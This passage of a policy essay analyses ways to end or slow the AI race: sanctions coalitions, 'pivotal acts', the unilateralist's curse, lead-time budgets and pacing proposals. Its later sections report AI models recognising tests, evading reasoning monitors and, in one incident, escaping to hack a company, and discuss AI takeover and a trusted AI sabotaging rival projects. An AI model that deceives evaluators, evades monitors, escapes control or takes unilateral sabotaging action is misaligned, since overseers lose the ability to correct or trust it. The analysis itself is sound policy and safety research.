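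That cost makes it hard to get started. Suppose that sanctions cost each member 2, that stopping a dangerous project is worth 5 to each, and that it takes ten countries to succeed. A country that acts alone loses 2 and achieves nothing, but if ten act together, each gains 3. The members could solve this part of the problem by agreeing to begin sanctions only once ten have signed. But if an eleventh country joined, any one of them could leave, avoid the cost and still benefit. The coalition would need to offer something only members could have, such as trade preferences or shared AI.

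The frontrunner could also retaliate. Many middle powers rely on the United States for defence, and their companies increasingly use American AI. Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection and its AI, and would need to frighten only a few important members to break the embargo. Chinese open-weight models would give the coalition some protection, since nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded. The coalition's leverage would still shrink as the leaders' AI improved. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore sanctions, so the coalition would have to act well before anyone was close to winning.

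Sanctions would have most influence on a government already unsure whether to race. They reduce what the winner can expect to gain, which in Roussel and colleagues' model makes the laggard stop sooner. A government that believed the winner would take everything would be much harder to dissuade, because it could expect to recover all its losses after it won. If Washington and Beijing each wanted to stop but did not trust the other, the coalition could also send inspectors from countries with no frontier project.

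## One actor stabilising the world alone

A company or state with powerful enough AI might end the race without allies, a treaty or threats. It could use its AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. AI safety researchers call this a pivotal act, a term introduced by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues define a pivotal act strictly so that nobody can stretch the term to cover ordinary useful work. The act must settle the outcome in humanity's favour, or at least make a good outcome far more likely. They compare AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red if safe and black if not. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not.

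A pivotal act does not have to involve force. One suggestion is to run simulated copies of the best human researchers at high speed, so that they can solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. But most of the debate is about acts that would forcibly shut down every other AGI project.

### The argument for a pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky starts from the claim that dangerous technology spreads quickly, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Even if the strongest developers all held back, he argues, weaker ones would eventually gain that ability unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

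Building only weak, safe AI would not let the leader stop the others. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. The leader would have to use its AI for something big enough to prevent this. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's AI chips, which he says he does not advocate and uses only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

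He also argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could shut down every dangerous project. If people could do this by means they already understood, they could do it today without better AI. They can't, because the other developers would resist and are about as capable. They would need an AI that could do things they could not work out for themselves, and such an AI could kill everyone if its developers had failed to align it.

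The argument that a safety-minded developer should act holds only if that developer is the first to have this kind of AI and can control it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to align such a system, so his argument is more useful as a measure of how good alignment would have to be than as a plan.

Part of the argument has held up well. Chinese open models trail the American frontier by only about three months, so a leader would probably have little time before others could build equally dangerous systems. The claim that nothing else could stop them is weaker, because Yudkowsky's exception, a worldwide halt to hardware and software progress, is close to what MIRI's draft treaty would try to bring about. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one of his defenders accepted that a treaty would help a great deal but still expected somebody in a small country to build AGI eventually.

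Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ways at once, none of which has to be decisive by itself. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Christiano adds that a company able to restrict everybody's computers by force would have a decisive strategic advantage and could just as easily dictate a new world order. He thinks governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

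The two also disagree about whether people could check an AI's plan before letting it act. Yudkowsky thinks that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be weaker than they are in that field. Christiano answers that in nearly every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than having it. The defender in the 2026 discussion said that understanding the plan might take months or years. A developer with a three-month lead might then have to choose between approving a plan it did not understand and letting its rivals catch up.

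### How the intention alone could do harm

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that planning a pivotal act would do harm even if nobody carried it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagines an organisation that plans to build AGI and then shut down all its competitors. Other organisations would not trust it or want to work with it. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and as it grew, they would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. If it built AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the organisation down or defend themselves, and might act rashly.

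Departing employees would tell others about the plan. Competitors would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Critch adds in a later essay that the head of such a company would have reason to fear the company's own staff. People prepared to break into other companies for the greater good might one day turn an AI against their employer for the same reason.

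These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of an organisation that has gone through this. Rivals might also be afraid whatever the leader intended, because anyone with such a powerful AI could use it against them. But a simple game supports his point about racing. It comes from an online post called *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, and has two equally capable developers, A and B. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and things staying as they are is worth 0. Suppose that each AI anyone builds brings a 30% risk of catastrophe, that building the first safe AI is worth 0.5, and that a rival's success is worth 0. A's expected payoffs are then:

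| | B holds back | B races, and the winner can stop the loser | B races, and the winner cannot stop the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| A races | 0.05 | −0.13 | −0.39 |

If the winner cannot stop the loser, A does better to hold back once B is racing, because a second AI would add a second 30% risk. But if the winner can stop the loser, only one AI gets built, so joining the race adds no danger. A then races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. A believable plan for a pivotal act can therefore make both developers race when one would otherwise have held back.

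In this example the risk of catastrophe is 30% either way, because one AI gets built in both cases. But the risk is fixed in the game, and two developers racing each other would probably take fewer precautions than a developer whose rival had given up.

Critch also doesn't think the danger from other AI projects means that the first company to build AGI must stop them itself. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that other projects would probably cause it if the world let them continue. But long before the company builds AGI, it will probably have surprising new capabilities that it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders, who can help regulate the technology. Critch even wants humanity to have ways of disabling a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

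Events in 2026 partly tested this idea. After Anthropic and OpenAI revealed what their newest AI could do, the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, but neither Washington nor Beijing agreed to one. A supporter of pivotal acts could reasonably say that regulation is coming too slowly. Still, the companies' leaders asked governments and competitors for help, as Critch had hoped, rather than announcing that they would stop everyone else themselves.

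### Pivotal processes

Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposes that many institutions bring about the change together, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed this network on the world, but a pivotal process if states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. Critch expects the coordination to be very difficult, but he thinks a process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and more practical because its organisers would not constantly alarm everyone else.

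Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen a frightening example of a pivotal act to be frank, and that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague." Another reader asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. Shutting it down could amount to attacking another country, possibly because of a false alarm.

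Yudkowsky is right that a process can involve as much force as an act. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would allow member countries to disrupt projects in countries that tried to build superintelligence. But if many governments have to agree before anyone uses force, one misguided company cannot act alone, and the countries affected may have consented to the rules.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want to rule out pivotal acts. He argued that a cautious project may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, yet make a disaster more likely overall. By blocking tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American regulators prevented some harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more. Similarly, every committee that a careful developer has to consult might give a careless developer time to catch up.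 Bensinger also worried that plans with many steps and participants would make mistakes harder to spot.

His other concern was that disapproval would stop people from discussing pivotal acts honestly. Then, if one later proved necessary, nobody would have thought it through, and some developer would rush into it at the last minute. This is a good reason for scholars to compare such plans openly, but it does not answer Critch's main objection, which is to AI developers making a pivotal act their aim.

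### One actor or many, sudden or gradual

Another participant in the debate wanted researchers to stop using the term "pivotal act". This critic thought it drew an artificial line between decisive acts and everything else, and encouraged people to imagine heroic deeds. Engineers make nuclear power stations safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next, even though armed men could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. The critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2% to 5%, while Bensinger placed most of his hope in one.

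Many small measures could together remove much of the danger, even if none were pivotal. Fifty measures that each removed 2% of the remaining danger would together remove about 64% of the original danger. But this works only if the measures don't all fail for the same reason, and a superintelligence that could defeat one safeguard might well defeat the others. Bensinger replied that AGI would be unlike anything in history, so experience with other complex systems is a poor guide to it. He also suspected that some people felt hopeful about gradual improvement only because they had never worked out how it would end the danger.

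This dispute mixes up two questions: how many actors bring about the change, and how suddenly it happens. Any combination is possible.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | A company disables all its rivals' hardware overnight | A state outgrows the others until it can dictate the rules |
| Many actors | The leading powers shut down every large AI data centre on an agreed day | Countries adopt security standards and monitoring one after another |

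Critch objects mainly to a single actor doing this, and the objections would apply much less to a sudden shutdown that governments had agreed on. The complaint about heroic deeds is mainly about suddenness. The "off switch" that Barnett and Scher recommend could work as abruptly as anything Yudkowsky describes, without any company planning to attack its competitors. So someone who thinks only a sudden change could come in time need not conclude that one actor has to make it.

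### How much time an act would buy

Destroying the world's AI chips once would gain little time. Suppose the stock of chips quadruples every year, and an actor destroys all of it but leaves the factories intact. Three quarters of those chips were made in the past year, so at the same rate the factories could replace the whole stock in 16 months. To gain more time, the actor would have to destroy the factories too, then use surveillance and force to stop anyone from rebuilding them for as long as the danger lasted.

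The extra time is also useful only if somebody can use it to make AI safe. Bensinger has objected to calling any delay of a few years a pivotal act. He counts such a delay only if it comes with a second plan that can succeed within that time. If researchers need six more years to make AI safe, the delay must last at least six years.

Thomas Cederborg's *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* (2024) distinguishes external from internal time pressure. An AI that shut down every competing project would remove the external pressure, but the people in charge of it might still be in a hurry, for instance because they disagreed about what to build next or feared losing power before they had built it. They could then choose the goals of a far more powerful AI before anyone noticed a serious flaw in them. Cederborg therefore wants researchers to start examining possible goals now, since a pivotal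 act might not give them time later.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten actors could each carry out a drastic act that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it wise. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With three actors, that chance would be 14%, and with twenty it would be 64%.

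This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even when all the actors want what is best for everyone and are right on average, because the most optimistic one decides what happens. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

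The unilateralist's curse affects AI development, since the developer that most underestimates the danger may be the first to build an unsafe system. Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act partly because of this. But the curse would apply to the act too, because the first developer to attempt it might be the one most overconfident about its own AI.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is for the actors to share their information and reasoning, though they may still disagree, and some information may be too dangerous to share.

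Each actor can also allow for the curse by itself. Before going ahead, it should imagine that it is the most optimistic actor and ask whether the act would still seem wise. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious it should be, using a model where each actor sees the true value of an act plus a random error, typically of about 1. If an act's true value is −1, a single actor has a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile, but with four actors there is about a 50% chance that at least one will. The best rule for four actors in their example is to go ahead only when the estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. The chance that anyone carries out the harmful act then falls to about 9%. An act with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, so the extra caution loses little.

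The third remedy is for each actor to defer to the group, whatever it privately believes. Actors can obey existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can choose to act only if it thinks most of the others would approve. If ten actors each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about three in a million, assuming their errors are independent. But AI developers read the same research and use similar methods, so they may all overlook the same flaw.

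A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that counting only the votes of those able to act can bias the result, because some people may have chosen not to acquire the ability. A vote among AGI companies would leave out everyone who had refused to build AGI because they thought it too dangerous, as well as almost everyone whose life the decision would affect.

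The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block something good. If ten countries can each veto a worthwhile treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing. A pivotal process that needed everyone's consent would therefore have its own version of the curse. Deciding by majority would reduce both problems.

One apparent objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember such dissenters' successes better than their failures. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much, in which case the curse was a useful counterweight. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends unilateral action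 more generally and observes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks that institutions already prevent much of the harm. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. A pivotal act would have even fewer safeguards than most uses of AI, because it might be impossible to correct afterwards.

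### The American atomic monopoly

One example that Bostrom and colleagues give is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

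The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. No other country has come as close to being able to stop all its rivals from acquiring a decisive technology.

The United States first tried to control atomic weapons by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the country at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries for secret work, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

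The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first, set up controls later and keep its veto. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign inspectors and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, which can't have reassured the Soviet Union. But a better offer might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb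 programme in August 1945. The first Soviet reactor started up only days before the vote.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should use its advantage while it lasted. In 1946 he argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Soviet Union should be pressed to accept international control of atomic energy and threatened with war if it refused. He expected the Soviet government would probably give way. By 1948 he was warning that a war after both sides had atomic bombs would be far worse than one before. He later played down these statements but acknowledged them in a 1959 BBC interview, by which time he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

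Some American officials had similar thoughts. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The government did not do so, for several reasons:

- **It had few bombs.** The United States had nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. Each took a large team about two days to assemble.
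- **An attack might not have worked.** In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have invaded much of western Europe.
- **It thought it had more time.** American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.
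- **It was unwilling.** An attack would have killed vast numbers of people in a country that had recently been an ally. Americans had also just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home.

A leader in AI might fail to act for much the same reasons. It might have too few chips to run its AI at the scale it needed, might not know how close its rivals were, and might put off a terrible decision until it was too late.

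In some ways, it could be easier for one actor to stabilise the world alone with AI than with atomic bombs. Atomic bombs could stop a programme only by killing people, but AI might find and disable hardware without killing anyone. A developer can also copy an AI, while the United States had to produce scarce uranium or plutonium for every bomb.

In other ways, acting alone would be harder now. China and Russia could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do during the American monopoly. That monopoly lasted four years, while the present lead in AI is only months. The leaders in AI are also companies, which their own governments could shut down. Finally, an AI powerful enough to stop all others might, unlike an atomic bomb, have goals of its own and turn out to be the unsafe system that its owner was trying to prevent.

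The United States also turned out not to need to act, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since its monopoly ended. Yudkowsky would say that inaction is too dangerous with AI, because a single unsafe system might kill everyone. But Russell, who was intelligent and wanted to save lives, also believed that waiting would probably lead to catastrophe. In his day only the American government could have acted on that belief. With AI, several companies and states might be able to act within months of each other, and any one of them could do so on a mistaken belief like his.

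## Whether a winner would have the time and the will to be safe

Winning an AI race would not make the winner's AI safe. Many people who want the United States to win reply that safety work can come later, because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead partly for this reason, so that America could "cash in" some of it for safety work. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, calls this strategy "dominance" and describes the lead as a "critical window to address safety concerns".

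The strategy works only if the winner has a lead, knows how long it is, is willing to use it for safety work, knows what work to do, and can tell when that work is done. It also assumes that the careful side will win. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States.

### Lead time as a budget

A developer with a three-month lead can pause development for up to three months before a rival catches up. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sorts strategies by how much delay the people in charge will accept.

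| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | One to nine months |
| D | About ten people inside the leading company | Almost none |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, though he now expects a smaller difference. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is one detailed proposal for the first row.

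Anyone who hopes to win first and be careful later is relying on Plan B or Plan C. The two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted would be enough for Plan B, but the current American lead over China, about three months on released models, is enough only for Plan C. A company may have even less time, because its time depends on its lead over the nearest competitor that would not also slow down, which may be another American company.

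A company that uses its lead for safety work gains the same amount of extra time whether it slows down or stops completely. Suppose it is three months ahead and drops to half its rival's speed. It loses half a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after six months. By then the company has done three months' worth of development, so it has gained three extra months for safety work, the same as if it had stopped for three months.

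The leader gains more time by slowing down if the rival depends on its work. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying or stealing that work, the rival slows to three quarters of its usual speed when the leader slows to half. The rival then needs twelve months to catch up, and the leader gains six extra months instead of three.

The leader also has to know how much time it has. Suppose its lead is equally likely to be one, three or five months. If it pauses for two months, there is a one in three chance that a rival overtakes it. A leader unwilling to accept that risk could pause for only one month, even though its average lead is three. Governments have misjudged their rivals' progress by much more than this. The CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb was nearly four years too late.

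### How a company might spend a short lead

Greenblatt also helped to write a plan, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI could take over AI research and safety research. It then stops improving the AI's general capabilities and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. Finally, it hands control of the process to the AI, which designs its own successors, deals with outside threats and makes the strategic decisions.

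The company stops late because more capable AI can do more of the safety work. Suppose AI makes safety research twice as fast today and ten times as fast at the planned stopping point. A two-month pause would accomplish as much as four months of research without AI if it happened today, and as much as twenty months if it happened at the stopping point. But if people must still do a quarter of the work, such as checking that they understand the results, at their own speed, the later speed-up is only 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10), or about 3.1, and the later pause would accomplish only about six months of research.

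Getting to the stopping point is dangerous because the company must handle AI that might already be scheming against it. The plan accepts some of this risk in exchange for more useful research time. A company with a large lead could stop earlier, but one only a few months ahead probably could not.

The company needs to keep part of its lead after the handover, because the trusted AI will still have careless competitors. If the company's safety methods barely slow development, it can give them away and its competitors may use them. If the methods slow development a lot, competitors in a hurry will ignore them and the race will continue. The trusted AI would then have to stay ahead of everyone else, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage their projects.

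The plan also includes ways to gain time. The company could use its AI to design better verification equipment for an international agreement, or to demonstrate the dangers to governments. Some alternatives would take far longer than a short lead allows. For example, running copies of human brains on computers, so that people could keep up with AI, might take three to five years even with huge amounts of AI labour.

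Greenblatt and his co-author write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and they recommend it only for a company that cannot get more time. The roadmap resembles *What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay about what to tell a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 but won't accept a delay of more than three months. The essay offers some suggestions, which its author considers nowhere near sufficient.

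### What a waiting period would cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would make every American frontier company spend some time on safety. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

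The law would also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. AI could still help with research, but each new model could not immediately speed up work on its successor.

If all progress stopped during the wait, 60 days would use up two thirds of a three-month lead and 90 days would use up all of it. The wait would apply to each new model, so six generations at 60 days each would add up to 360 days, nearly four times the present lead.

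The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, had used the same model a day earlier in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

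| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. Both analyses depend on the same model, so they support each other less than they seem to. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

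On these numbers, a 60-day wait would use up more than the whole American lead. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, they would catch up before the Americans reached superintelligence. The wait might slow them too, since they rely on American models, but a law that applied only in America would still leave little time for any other safety measure.

However, 126 days is much less than anyone in this debate thinks safety requires. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's September essay, in which he hoped that pacing would provide "even an extra year or two". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless,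 and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

### How much a few months of research could achieve

AI can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents at Anthropic that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

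All ten were failures that people already knew how to measure, so an agent could try a fix and see whether the score improved. A winner would most fear an AI that hid its goals until nobody could stop it, and researchers have no reliable way to measure that. They would have to judge which research was promising before they knew the results.

AI is much worse at this kind of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. They scored close to chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so Astra is probably no worse than guessing. But the results give no sign that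 newer models are improving.

Weak judgement matters more when AI produces many ideas. Suppose a company chooses among eight proposals in a knockout contest, where the best proposal must win three comparisons. If each comparison is right 60% of the time, the best proposal wins 22% of the time. At 77%, it wins 46% of the time. Even good human judges would often choose the wrong proposal, and they would need much longer to read them all.

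Training AI to behave well has also had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though they had practised giving advice rather than acting. But models trained directly on cases like those in the test improved only on that test and not on separate audits. A developer that trained its AI to pass a safety test might therefore learn very little about how the AI would behave elsewhere.

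Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 18 months, because fully explaining what happens inside a neural network has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

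The team's eighteen-month timetable is a problem for anyone who hopes to win first and do this work afterwards, because it is six times as long as the present American lead. AI might speed up the work, but it would also speed up the development of the systems that need checking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

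Some researchers have concluded that the careful work must come before the next big advance. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2022 that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, told an interviewer in November 2026 that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

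### Knowing when the work is done

A winner that had made its AI safe would still need good evidence that it was safe before continuing. Tests provide less evidence if the AI can recognise them, because an AI with bad goals could behave well until the test was over.

Suppose half of all new systems are misaligned. Aligned systems always pass a safety test, and misaligned ones pass only if they recognise it as a test. If they recognise it 10% of the time, a system that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If they recognise it 80% of the time, the chance is 44%, only slightly below the 50% chance before the test. Repeating the same test would not help much if a misaligned system recognised it every time.

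OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), records more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make it harder to rule out that Astra has hidden goals, though neither shows that it does. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which showed that a developer can lose control of a system it is still testing.

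A company that can't tell when its AI is safe has no natural point at which to end a pause, so it will probably end it when a rival gets close. Greenblatt and his co-author acknowledge that a company following their plan might go ahead despite a substantial risk, without knowing exactly how large it was.

### Whether the leader would choose to wait

Amodei has proposed slowing AI progress but never stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress that would "still seem fast". In November he wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

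Amodei thinks a careful leader can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that being in front makes this work better but also speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's success pushes competitors to copy its safety practices but also to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers those practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei has the better argument if the practices that spread are good enough to make up for the lost time, but nobody has measured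 the benefit of those practices or how much time is lost.

Anthropic has shown some willingness to give up some of its lead for safety. On 30 November it promised that when a model advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

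The training delay probably gains less time than it seems to. Lifland calculates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate because Anthropic's other research continued. The 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept up that wait throughout the intelligence explosion, the 37-day delay Gould and Bostock calculate would be about 40% of a three-month lead.

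It is still much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had already fallen below their initial price. But a company owned by its founders would also have reason to keep the wait short if it expected competitors to overtake it. Amodei is willing to accept a longer wait if the law imposes it on his competitors too, as one would expect of someone in a trust dilemma.

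The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid this, whatever its competitors do. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If six more generations of Claude led to disaster, he reckons, a 14-day wait for each would delay it by 84 days.

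A company that stopped alone would gain little time directly, because a rival two months behind would reach the same point in at most two months. The case for stopping depends on whether it would persuade others. Greenblatt and his co-author see this as a real possibility, since giving up first place would be a sacrifice and a convincing signal to governments. The company could also put all its staff to work on safety and give the results to whoever overtook it. But they doubt that any chief executive would agree to stop. They expect companies to rush past the sensible stopping point while claiming that people are still in charge, until those people are too slow to follow what is happening.

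### Limits that rivals could share

Companies could pause without losing their leads if they all agreed to stop at the same point. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes such a proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

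To measure ability, they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10. Researchers can calculate it easily and use it to compare models from different companies on the same text.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making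 it better at predicting text. The limit might therefore encourage the training most likely to teach AI to seek rewards in unintended ways.

Kaplan's criticism applies to perplexity, not to the idea of a shared limit. Any other measure of ability would need tests that a developer could not manipulate and an AI could not deliberately fail. Lifland prefers to limit how much compute companies can use for AI research, because nobody yet knows how to judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Outsiders can count chips, but the same number of chips produces more capable AI as algorithms improve.

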